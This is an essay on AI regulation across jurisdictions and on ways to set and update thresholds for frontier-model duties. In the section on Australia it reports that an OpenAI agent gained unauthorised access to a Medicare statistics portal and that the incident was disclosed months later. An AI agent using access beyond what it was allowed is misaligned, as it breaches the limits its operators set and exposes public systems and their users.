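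General-purpose models remain mostly outside the act, which excludes some natural-language tools. In a discrimination case, a developer shares liability only if the deployer used the technology as the developer intended. If an employer ignores the developer's instructions and has a general assistant rank job applicants, the employer alone would probably be liable for any discrimination. That is reasonable if the developer really discourages such use, but less so if it mentions the restriction only in the small print.

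Colorado's early start led to two years of uncertainty, and Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups have complained about how little time they have to comply with the new rules. But starting again gave the state a more recent text. The 2024 act would have been 25 months old if it had taken effect in June 2026, while the wording of its replacement will be less than eight months old in January.

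### Brazil's mixture of European drafts

In Brazil, a commission of legal experts delivered a draft AI law to the Senate in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, introduced it as Bill 2338 in May 2023. The bill followed the EU's proposal in banning some uses and listing others as high-risk. It also gave people the right to have a decision explained, to contest it and to have a human review it. These rights built partly on Brazil's data protection law.

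The 2023 text dealt with general-purpose systems in one sentence. Providers had to assess a system's level of risk before selling it. For a general-purpose system, the assessment had to include the uses the provider indicated for it. This kept the EU's original assumption that the provider could name the uses in advance.

The Senate passed a much longer version on 10 December 2024. It defines general-purpose and generative AI and has a section of duties for their developers. A developer must assess whether its system poses systemic risk. If it does, the developer must test the system, document foreseeable risks and any it could not remove, use only properly governed training data, summarise that data and try to reduce energy use. The Senate also wanted AI companies to pay the owners of copyrighted works they used for training, which the EU Act does not require.

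The Brazilian bill takes the term "systemic risk" from the final EU Act, but several of its duties are closer to the amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. EU negotiators had dropped those duties, or reduced them to documentation, a year before the Brazilian vote. Hawaii similarly copied a version of Utah's signature law that Utah had already rewritten. The older European wording may stay current longer in Brazil because, like Parliament's amendments, the bill has no compute threshold to update. It defines systemic risk by a system's possible effects on people's rights, so a developer may not know whether it has the extra duties until a regulator interprets the definition.

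The bill is now in the Chamber of Deputies, where Aguinaldo Ribeiro is responsible for proposing a text. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed a vote. Ribeiro's report was still unfinished, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, and Motta wanted an agreement with the Senate first, according to Lins (2026) in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. If deputies change the bill, it must return to the Senate, so agreeing in advance could save months. In late August the bill was still among Ribeiro's priorities during the election campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). The Chamber does not appear to have voted since.

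| | Early text | Later text | What happened to the rules on general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | June 2022: duties for high-impact systems, with no list of them | November 2023: seven classes of high-impact system | The minister proposed them, and they lapsed with the bill in January 2025 |
| Colorado | May 2024: reasonable care and impact assessments for high-risk AI | May 2026: notices, explanations and human review | Legislators removed them before passing the first act |
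| Brazil | May 2023: EU-style risk levels and rights for people affected | December 2024: adds copyright payments and a section on general-purpose AI | The Senate passed them, and they await a vote in the Chamber |

Other Brazilian institutions have issued AI rules without having to wait for Bill 2338. In 2025 the National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, adopted rules on how courts may use AI. They require audits and give courts 72 hours to report serious problems with generative AI. In 2026 the country's top electoral court issued rules on AI-generated campaign material. Both sets of rules are in force.

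### What twenty jurisdictions have adopted

Three cases can't show how common copying is. The broadest evidence comes from Schwab and colleagues, who compared the rules on general-purpose AI in the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions. They left out the United States and China, where companies train the most capable models. The sample includes large economies such as Japan, India and the United Kingdom, and smaller ones such as Kenya and Peru.

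Five researchers collected laws, guidelines, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026. They kept the 101 documents that defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or that dealt with risks specific to such systems. They then recorded every provision on four subjects: assessing systemic risk; evaluating AI; banning uses or abilities and detecting violations; and reporting serious incidents. They found 382 provisions and recorded 205 cases in which a complete search for one of the subjects found nothing.

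Versions of Anthropic's Claude model proposed the coding for most of the provisions, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction. The researchers could not read Arabic, German, Hebrew or Korean well, so they relied on machine translation for those languages and had experts settle doubtful passages.

Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these, Brazil 18, the United Kingdom 12 and Korea 8. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. These include France and Germany, where the EU's rules apply directly.

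Of the 101 documents, 42 define general-purpose AI or something equivalent. Only five of the twenty binding documents contain a definition, compared with nearly half of the others. Twenty-seven of the definitions are for the term "generative AI" and only eight are for "general-purpose AI".

Seventeen jurisdictions have at least one definition. Fifteen of them cover a model if it fits a written description, produces a certain kind of content, or both. Only the EU and Korea also use a capability trigger, such as a compute threshold, or let an authority designate a model. Korea's minister can't designate a model below the threshold.

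A description like "a model that generates text or images" doesn't become obsolete as quickly as a compute threshold such as 10^25 FLOP. But it covers both a hobbyist's small model and the most capable one in the world, so it is hard to attach demanding duties to it, and most jurisdictions haven't tried.

The survey is a working paper, and its numbers need careful interpretation. The researchers counted one provision per section of a document, so a high count reflects how much a jurisdiction has written, not how strict its rules are. They based their categories partly on the EU AI Act, which makes the EU look more complete than it otherwise might. They chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages don't describe the world as a whole. The paper is also inconsistent about Korea. According to its abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their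 models, but the detailed results include Article 30 of the Korean Act as such a requirement.

### Old mandates and new models

Schwab and colleagues did not find any jurisdiction outside the EU that had adopted by name the EU's category of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable. This suggests that copying the EU's rules on models is uncommon. Other jurisdictions have been more willing to adopt the EU's older idea of high-risk uses.

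Most of the jurisdictions surveyed have given existing institutions the job of supervising AI. The survey counted 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI. Nearly four in five existed before they took on that role, and only nine are dedicated AI regulators. This helps explain why so many binding rules lack a definition. A financial regulator already knows which banks it supervises, so it can give them duties without saying exactly which models those duties cover.

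The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects the financial companies it licenses to have outside experts review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. Banks already check other suppliers this way. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells banks to report suspicions that arise from deepfakes or other uses of generative AI through the same channel they use for other suspicious activity. India's computer emergency team added attacks that use AI to the list of incidents that organisations should report within six hours.

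Recommendations from a body with enforcement powers, which the researchers call enforceable soft law, can be very effective. Fifteen of the survey's 55 provisions of this kind are in the five documents on financial services. A bank that ignored its regulator's advice would expect questions at the next inspection. Regulators can also revise guidance without a vote in parliament. One Chilean expert thought this helped them keep up with technology better than legislators, but did some harm to democracy.

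But an existing regulator can only use the powers it has. If an AI agent at a bank makes a serious mistake that involves no data breach, service failure or suspicious payment, the bank may have nothing to report under the older rules. In Bennett Moses's terms, those rules are under-inclusive. Their reporting triggers may be far older than the EU AI Act, and they became outdated without anyone copying a foreign law.

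These regulators also have little power over model developers. Of the 97 provisions in sector-specific documents, only four call for evaluating a general-purpose model itself, and none of the four is enforceable. A bank regulator can tell a bank to test its chatbot, but can't order the underlying model's developer to fix the model.

The survey doesn't prove that copying is rare. It did not examine how each text was drafted, and it offers the reliance on old institutions only as a hypothesis. Because it looked for rules on general-purpose AI, it would also have missed many laws that copied only the EU's high-risk duties.

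Their results on bills point the other way. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have all drafted laws with binding duties for AI developers, but none had passed by the end of July. A Chilean expert said Chile's bill was closely modelled on the EU Act and that companies, academics and campaign groups had all opposed it at public hearings. Chile's government, which took office in March 2026, has not supported it. Copied rules on general-purpose AI seem fairly common in bills but rare in force, which is a good reason not to judge the EU's influence by counting proposals.

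### Forecasts of a Brussels effect

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, then researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the most detailed early forecast in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They thought parts of the EU's AI rules would probably spread in both ways Bradford had described, through companies and through foreign legislatures. They considered the effect through companies especially likely for large American firms selling high-risk AI. They wrote before the EU had agreed on duties for general-purpose models, so their forecast mainly covered the rules on particular uses of AI.

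Marco Almada and Anca Radu were less enthusiastic in *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024), pointing out that the Act relies on the methods of product safety law, which are a poor fit for protecting fundamental rights. If other countries copied it, they might spread weaker protection than the EU wanted to promote. In *Brussels Effect or Experimentalism?* (2025), Ben Crum, a Dutch political scientist, questioned the idea of a fixed European standard and saw more promise in regulators learning from experience and revising their rules.

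Companies have less reason to apply the EU's AI rules worldwide than they had with its data protection law, the GDPR. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by Christoph (2026) that the GDPR forced companies to rebuild how they stored and handled data, and that running a second, weaker system for other markets made little sense. But AI developers can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full paperwork. They can also withhold a product from the EU. Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 model, released in 2024, excluded people and companies based there.

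The argument is weaker for the most capable models. Iradukunda (2025), whom Schwab and colleagues also cite, notes that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself. A developer that trains a model to refuse help with biological weapons, in order to satisfy the AI Office, has little reason to train a less careful one for Brazil. People in Brazil benefit without a Brazilian law, but they can't rely on this, because Brazil's authorities have no right to see the test results and a developer can change the settings or filters it uses outside Europe.

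It is also hard to tell how much of this is due to the EU. Leading developers were publishing safety frameworks before the Code of Practice existed, and California now requires them too.

The record among legislatures is mixed. Korea passed a lighter version of the EU's AI Act. Vietnam and Kazakhstan, which are not in the survey, passed AI laws in late 2025 that sort systems by risk. Switzerland has largely left the matter to the EU and, according to an expert who reviewed the survey, relies on the Act's reach beyond the EU's borders. But Canada's bill lapsed, Colorado replaced its first act, and the bills in Brazil and Chile are stalled. The EU has also postponed its own high-risk duties, which has given other governments another reason to wait.

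Siegmann and Anderljung were right that the EU's categories would spread. Legislators on several continents now write about high-risk systems, developers and deployers. The duties have spread much less, especially those on general-purpose models. Four years is a short time to judge by, since South Africa took 18 years to pass a law based on the EU's 1995 data protection directive. But that directive restricted data transfers to countries with weak laws, and the AI Act puts no similar pressure on foreign governments.

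### Australia's late start

Australia has changed its approach to AI several times while other jurisdictions were writing their laws. In 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources used its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* to consult the public on duties for risky uses. The government later preferred to rely on existing regulators, with advice from a new AI Safety Institute, as the department explained in *Keep Australians safe*. In July 2026 the government announced national standards for AI in the Prime Minister's *AI in Australia's interests*. White & Case called this a reversal in its *Australian AI Update*, because the standards would be mandatory, and expected legislation in early 2027.

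The government faced a more specific problem after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June 2026. OpenAI told the government only months later. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new regulator and duties for frontier AI companies. According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, companies would have to assess risks, secure their models during development and use, allow independent evaluations, publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst violations.

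Most of these duties resemble those in California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, so Australia can learn from how companies have complied with both. Independent evaluation would go further than California's law, which lets companies decide how to assess their models. The plan would also change Australia's position in the survey considerably. Schwab and colleagues found more provisions on general-purpose AI in Australia than anywhere else outside the EU, but all the binding ones applied only to particular sectors.

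The Australian government has not said how it will decide which companies are covered, and it has set no date for introducing the bill. It describes the companies as developers of "the most technologically advanced models", according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). That description would keep up with the technology, but a company near the frontier couldn't be sure whether it qualified. If Australia copied the 10^26 FLOP threshold instead, the figure would be more than three years old when the bill reached parliament.

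Neither approach fits the Medicare incident well. An agent with the right tools and poor supervision can break into a portal even if its model is a year behind the best. Australia could limit the expensive duties, such as independent evaluation, to the leading developers, but require every company that runs AI agents to report unauthorised access. Reporting costs little unless something goes wrong, so it doesn't need a threshold.

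A duty to report serious incidents needs a deadline. Schwab and colleagues found only three provisions in their survey that stated both how soon someone had to report a serious incident and what would happen if they didn't. Even the EU's duty on developers of models with systemic risk only requires a report "without undue delay". Albanese has promised significant penalties, but so far his government has said only that companies must report rapidly.

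## Proposals for thresholds that update by formula or review

If Australia puts a compute threshold in its bill, it can also specify how the threshold will change. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes two ways to do this. Legislators can set a number and tell a regulator to update it, as the EU did, or they can use an auto-updating threshold, which changes according to a formula or comparison in the law.

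Governments already use such formulas outside AI. Some US consumer credit rules stop applying above a certain loan size, which the government adjusts every year in line with consumer prices. EU statisticians count people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60% of their country's median. In both cases, officials can rely on a statistic that a public body collects and publishes on time, but no public body does this for AI training.

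### Raising the limit at a fixed rate

An indexed threshold grows by the same factor every year:

T(t) = T0 × g^(t − t0)

A formula could update the threshold by multiplying it by a fixed growth factor each year. A legislature would have to write the starting threshold, the starting year and the growth factor into the law, and specify the day each new threshold takes effect. Starting from the EU's 10^25 FLOP in 2023 with a growth factor of 4.5, the threshold for 2026 would be 10^25 × 4.5^3, or about 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

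The result depends heavily on the growth factor. Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth a year has a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold.

| Yearly growth factor | Limit in 2026 | Limit in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 6.1 × 10^27 |
| 4 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^29 |
| 4.5 | 9.1 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^29 |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 7.8 × 10^29 |
| 6 | 2.2 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^30 |

In 2030, a legislature that chose six would have a limit 17 times as high as one that chose four, although both figures are within Epoch AI's range.

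Growth in training compute may also slow. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the increase since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, after which extending them further would probably not be worthwhile. Epoch AI also notes that the top companies have been increasing their computing power faster than the world as a whole, which they can't keep doing once they hold most of the world's supply. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If training runs slowed to that rate in 2027 while the law kept its growth factor of 4.5, the limit would rise almost six times as much as the largest runs by 2030.

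The formula already gives a limit of 9 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly twice the estimated compute used to train Grok 4, the largest known training run. The law might therefore not cover any publicly known model.

An indexed limit would certainly exempt some very capable models. As backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic disclosed in early December that most of the Claude models it released this year took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train, including reinforcement learning, and many took considerably less. These include models that were more capable than any before them. Some of the leading companies' new models evidently don't exceed the current limit in California and New York, although it was reasonable to assume they all did, given how fast training runs had grown. An indexed limit would be nine times higher.

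A rising limit also exempts models that trail the best ones but are still dangerous. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model was about as good at cybersecurity tasks as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. With a growth factor of 4.5, the limit more than doubles in that time. An open-weight model that caught up using the same amount of compute could therefore fall below the new limit, even though the closed model had exceeded the old one.

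Some researchers want the limit to fall instead, because training keeps getting more efficient. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. An index would then divide the limit by that factor each year. After three years at a factor of 60, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would fall to 4.6 × 10^19, which a graphics card performing 10^14 operations a second would reach in about five days. Regulators could not monitor every such card, and the range of estimates is too wide for a legislature to sensibly choose a factor.

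Heim and Koessler treat the pace of these gains as the fastest the limit might need to fall. It might need to fall more slowly because society may get better at defending itself, for example by using AI to find and fix software flaws, which would make a model of a given ability less dangerous. They also warn that a falling limit could burden many small developers, because more efficient training lets startups and academics build capable models.

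*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators adjust the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. This avoids forecasting, but regulators would still need to choose the tests and find out how much compute the model took.

### A fraction of the largest training run

Heim and Koessler also suggest tying the limit to the model with the most training compute at any given time, perhaps setting it ten times lower:

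limit = largest known training run ÷ 10

Grok 4's training used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the limit would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about one-eighteenth of the indexed limit. Legislators would not have to predict the growth of training runs, and the limit would stop rising if that growth stopped. The AI Diffusion Rule's clause on open-weight models used a similar comparison.

Kumar and Manning compared relative limits with fixed ones by extrapolating from trends in a database of AI models. By the end of 2028, they expected:

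- 165 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% confidence interval of 103 to 306
- 81 models above 10^26 FLOP, with an interval of 45 to 148.

They then forecast how many models developers would release each year within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The median stays at 14 to 16 a year, with an interval of 6 to 35. These counts are not directly comparable with the totals for fixed limits, which include models from earlier years. Still, the main attraction of a relative limit is that a regulator could hire enough staff for about 15 new models a year and expect that number to stay roughly the same.

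Kumar and Manning acknowledge that selection effects in their database limit their analysis. Epoch AI's forecasts have a similar problem because they count only notable models that developers have announced and whose compute Epoch can estimate. Epoch says the true number of models above a threshold could easily be four times higher if the threshold is well below the largest training runs.

The larger difficulty is finding out how much compute the largest run used. Grok 4's figure is an outside estimate. If the true figure were half or twice as large, the legal limit would be 2.5 × 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A company might also have finished a much larger run in secret, which would keep the limit lower than legislators intended and leave its smaller rivals with duties they should no longer have. Even Anthropic's disclosure didn't identify the models it covered, so forum users had to guess which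 Claude models had used more than 10^26 FLOP.

A law with a relative limit would have to make developers report the compute used in each large training run, let officials check the reports, and set a date for publishing the new limit. Officials could keep the reports confidential and publish only the limit, but anyone could multiply it by ten to recover the compute figure it was based on.

The law would also need a standard way of counting compute. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note that training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and that it is unclear whether the repeated work should count twice. They add that if a model keeps learning after its release, all the compute used to run it might count as training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends regularly updating the accounting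 standards as well as the thresholds. Otherwise, a threshold could update automatically while the method of measuring compute went out of date.

A small follower jurisdiction can hardly collect this information itself. It can require reports from companies that sell models there, but the company with the largest training run may not be one of them. The jurisdiction would have to rely on a foreign regulator's figures or on Epoch AI's estimates, and using Epoch AI's estimates would give a private research group considerable influence over its law.

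### Regulating developers by their spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Duties would apply to the company's activities as a whole, regardless of any particular model's size.

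Proponents of a threshold based on company spending argue that legislators would seldom need to change it, because leading AI companies change much less quickly than their models do. Generalist officials can also follow changes in companies' spending more easily than changes in training methods. American financial regulators already base many duties on an institution's size, partly because financial products change so quickly.

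Anthropic's disclosure supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's case. A leading company that trains its models efficiently might stay below a limit of 10^26 FLOP but still spend far more than $1 billion a year. They made the same point with o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. It was better at mathematics and coding than many larger models, and training it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP.

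Regulating the company also covers dangers that don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or let a malicious employee tamper with its safety systems. The regulator also would not have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one, because the company could report regularly on everything it was developing.

Research spending is probably a better test than the revenue test in California and New York, because it would cover a startup that spends heavily before it has many customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider applying the law only to companies that exceed both a spending limit and a compute limit. This would exempt large companies that train only modest models, but it would again miss companies that train capable models efficiently enough to stay under the compute limit.

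Companies could try to avoid the limit by splitting research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few companies are at the forefront of AI that evasion would be obvious. Their argument seems right for large American companies.

It is harder to answer the objection that small developers escape. If chip performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year and training becomes three times more efficient each year, the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about 4.5-fold a year:

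yearly fall in cost = 1.49 × 3 ≈ 4.5

A training run that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $50 million in two years. A company that repeated it could stay far below the spending limit, even if the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread this way, and say they don't have a very good answer. They recommend making critical infrastructure more resilient, and argue that the leading companies will need special supervision in any case.

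A country that copies the $1 billion limit may also struggle to enforce it against foreign developers. Its legislature could define which research counts and require every developer that sells a general-purpose model there to declare its group's worldwide spending. But a foreign company that publishes a model for free download may have no local office, customers or assets, so officials would have little way to check its accounts or make it pay a fine.

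### Making officials decide on time

Legislators can also leave the threshold to human judgment and set a date for the decision. California's yearly review is a weak version of this because the legislature can ignore the recommendations. A stronger clause would let the regulator change the threshold.

Heim and Koessler thought officials should examine the American executive order's threshold at least every couple of months, but officials could hardly have changed it that often. Charlie Bullock and colleagues explain in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* that American agencies normally have to publish a proposal, consider public comments and wait 30 to 60 days after publishing the final rule. This takes from several months to several years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several more months. Legislatures can shorten these procedures or set a deadline,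 but this gives the public less time to find mistakes.

The law should also say what happens if officials miss the deadline. Under SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, the 10^26 figure would have stayed in force after 1 January 2027 until the state agency adopted a new one. This avoids a gap in the law but gives anyone who prefers the old figure a reason to delay the update. The default could instead be an indexed figure, which officials would have to act to change if they thought it too high or too low.

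Deadlines also make it easier to challenge inaction in court. The European Commission must update its threshold only "when necessary", whereas the US Clean Air Act requires a review of air quality limits every five years. When the Environmental Protection Agency fell behind on reviewing its limit for airborne particles, the American Lung Association sued, and in 1994 a federal court ordered the agency to complete the review.

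A sunset clause goes further by ending the rule on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. This is risky if they can't agree. The Export Administration Act, the statute behind the American computer limits, lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept its regulations in force under emergency powers until Congress passed a replacement in 2018. The deadline did not prompt the intended reconsideration. A sunset clause for an AI threshold would also strengthen companies that want no rule, because the rule would end if legislators did nothing. A legislature could limit this risk by letting only the figure expire and keeping the duties in force.

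Requiring the regulator to justify leaving the threshold unchanged seems more promising. Each year, it would have to publish the number of models above the threshold and list the most dangerous models it knew of below it, then either propose a new figure or explain why the old one still worked. Congress did the opposite with computer exports by making the president justify each increase. Those increases took effect even though GAO found the justifications inadequate, so a court or parliamentary committee would need the power to send back a poor explanation.

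The power to update thresholds should be explicit and reasonably broad. Bullock and colleagues warn that since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, American courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Even an explicit power to change the compute figure might not let officials switch to a different measure when training compute stops being a useful one.

### Referring to another jurisdiction's law

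A follower jurisdiction can avoid setting its own threshold by using a dynamic reference. Its law might apply to "any model with systemic risk under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as amended from time to time". If the Commission set a new threshold, the follower jurisdiction would then adopt it on the same day.

In *Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law* (2008), the American law professor Michael Dorf argues that such references are common because they save legislative work, can lead to better rules and help jurisdictions coordinate. But he argues that they also hand over lawmaking power, so a democracy loses some control over its own laws. The harder it is for a country to withdraw the reference, the closer it comes to giving up sovereignty.

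The Lacey Act, a long-standing American example, makes it illegal to import or trade in fish, wildlife or plants obtained in violation of foreign law. A change to Honduras's fishing rules can therefore affect what an American may legally import, even though Congress never voted on it.

*The Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law* (Larkin, 2015) examines whether Congress can adopt a foreign law along with its future amendments, given that the US Constitution requires both houses to pass a bill and present it to the president. Courts let Congress delegate decisions to American agencies if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow, and Bullock and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both in 1935. Delegation to a foreign legislature is harder to defend because that legislature takes no guidance from Congress and does not answer to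 American voters. A static copy avoids this objection because Congress can read the text before adopting it.

One Lacey Act prosecution illustrates the practical problems. American courts convicted several people of importing lobster tails from Honduras that broke Honduran size or packaging rules. After the trial, a Honduran court declared the size limit invalid, and the Honduran government took the defendants' side, though it had earlier helped the prosecutors. An American appeals court upheld the convictions in 2003, relying on what Honduran officials had said at the time of the trial. The importers had needed to know another country's rules, in another language, when that country's own government gave inconsistent accounts of them.

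References to the EU AI Act would cause fewer translation problems in countries that use English, French, Spanish or Portuguese than in Korea or Japan, because the EU does not publish its laws in Korean or Japanese. Companies also need notice of changes, so a country that refers to the Act should publish each amendment in its own official journal and allow some time before it applies.

A follower would also share the source's delays. If it had adopted a dynamic reference to Article 51 in 2024, its threshold would have stayed at 10^25 FLOP for as long as the Commission left it there. A dynamic reference to the whole AI Act would have brought in all the changes in the Digital Omnibus, so a follower that wanted only the new ban on sexual deepfake systems would also have postponed the high-risk duties.

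One compromise is to adopt each foreign amendment automatically unless the government or parliament objects within a set period, such as 60 days. This keeps the law current even if no one acts, while the adopting jurisdiction retains the final decision. Legislators could also limit automatic adoption to technical figures and lists, and vote on new duties themselves.

American states could do something similar with a federal definition. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado proposes that Congress have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition of frontier models and a process for updating it regularly. If California, New York and Illinois all referred to that definition, none would have to wait for the others before changing its threshold.

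### Choosing a design

| Design | Predictability | Accuracy | Administrative capacity needed | Exposure to lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indexed compute | High, since anyone can calculate future limits | Poor if growth changes or training becomes more efficient | Very little | Mainly when legislators choose the growth factor |
| Relative compute | Moderate, since one large run can move the limit | Good for the largest models, poor for small dangerous ones | High, because officials must check the largest run | Over counting methods and disclosure |
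| Developer spending | High for companies well above the limit | Good for leading companies, poor for small or foreign ones | Moderate, because officials must check company accounts | Over the amount and which research counts |
| Timetabled decisions | Moderate, since companies know the date but not the result | Potentially the best, if officials are competent | High | High before every decision |
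| Dynamic reference | Depends on the source | The same as the source's | Little, apart from translation and notice | Mostly in the source jurisdiction |

Lobbying is easiest to overlook when a threshold is set by dynamic reference to another jurisdiction's rule. France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold partly to help their own companies. A country that refers to the EU figure would adopt the outcome without having taken part in the debate, even if it had no AI companies to protect.

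A large jurisdiction with a capable regulator could decide which companies must report based on how much they spend as developers, and set a compute threshold each year for more demanding duties. Companies would know in advance whether they were likely to be regulated, and officials would receive the information they need to update the threshold. The regulator would need a separate power over small developers with dangerous models.

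A small country is probably better off adopting a foreign threshold by reference, with a right to object to changes. It would need a few officials to read amendments and judge whether to accept them, which is much less work than measuring training runs. It should also set a date for reviewing the reference, in case the foreign jurisdiction stops updating its rule or repeals it.

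## Proposals for thresholds based on measured capability

A regulator that looks only at computation or spending can overlook a small company with a dangerous model. A threshold based on measured capability avoids this in principle, because it depends on what testers find a model can do. They can test for one dangerous ability, combine the results of many ordinary tests into an index, or measure how well the model predicts text.

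### Tests for one dangerous ability

The leading AI companies already set thresholds for dangerous abilities in their safety frameworks, where they promise stricter safeguards for models that reach them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process itself with laboratory equipment. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used similar descriptions.

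A legislature could copy such a description, and it would probably stay useful as models change because it doesn't mention their size or training method. But it needs a baseline for judging how much help a model gives. OpenAI uses the tools people had in 2021. If it used today's tools instead, a strong open-weight model would make every equally capable model look harmless, since novices could already get the same help elsewhere. The threshold would relax automatically, as the AI Diffusion Rule's did.

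The most direct test is an uplift trial. Researchers randomly assign novices to work with or without the model, then compare how many in each group complete a harmless version of a dangerous task. Suppose 30% succeed with the model and 18% succeed without it, an uplift of 12 percentage points. With 50 people in each group, the 95% margin of error is about 17 points, so the model may have made no difference. Groups of 500 would cut the margin to about 5 points, but few developers could recruit a thousand people for every new model.

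Companies often choose safeguards without knowing for certain whether a model has reached a capability threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for weapons-related capabilities. A law could similarly impose duties on developers unless they show that their models are below the threshold. This would be hardest on small developers, who can least afford the trials needed to show this.

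A capability threshold also doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung advise companies to decide first how much added risk they will accept, use that figure when setting capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds, because risk is harder to estimate. Suppose a government will accept an increase of one in a thousand in the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack, and a model raises the chance of success by one in a thousand for each group that attempts one. Nobody knows how many groups would try each year, and the added risk would be at the limit if one did but about ten times the limit if ten did.

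Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ultimately define acceptable risk. A jurisdiction that copies a capability threshold adopts someone else's judgment of how much risk is acceptable, often without the estimates behind it.

### One scale for many benchmarks

An ordinary benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. On MMLU, a long multiple-choice exam from 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly get above 93% without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting their scores. A legal threshold of 90% would have looked demanding in 2023, but GPT-4.1 passed it two years later, and raising the threshold could not have distinguished later models from one another.

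Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks to get around this. It uses item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Every model has an ability and every benchmark has a difficulty, both on the same scale:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *a* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A program finds the values that best fit all the known results. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that testers don't have to run every model on every benchmark, because the method can estimate a model's ability from any subset of them. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

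For example, an old benchmark might have a difficulty of 110 and a new one a difficulty of 150, with *a* equal to 0.1 for both.

| Model's index score | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 88% | 12% |
| 140 | 95% | 27% |
| 150 | 98% | 50% |
| 160 | 99% | 73% |

The last two models differ by one percentage point on the old benchmark, less than the share of faulty questions in MMLU, but by 23 points on the new one. Epoch can keep adding harder benchmarks, so a threshold of 155 would remain meaningful after the old benchmarks stopped being informative.

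But the scores are estimates. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval includes a possible threshold of 155 and is as wide as about six months of progress at the recent rate. Adding a benchmark also changes the estimates for older models, so an unchanged model could cross the threshold years after its release. A law could avoid such changes by using each model's score on a fixed date.

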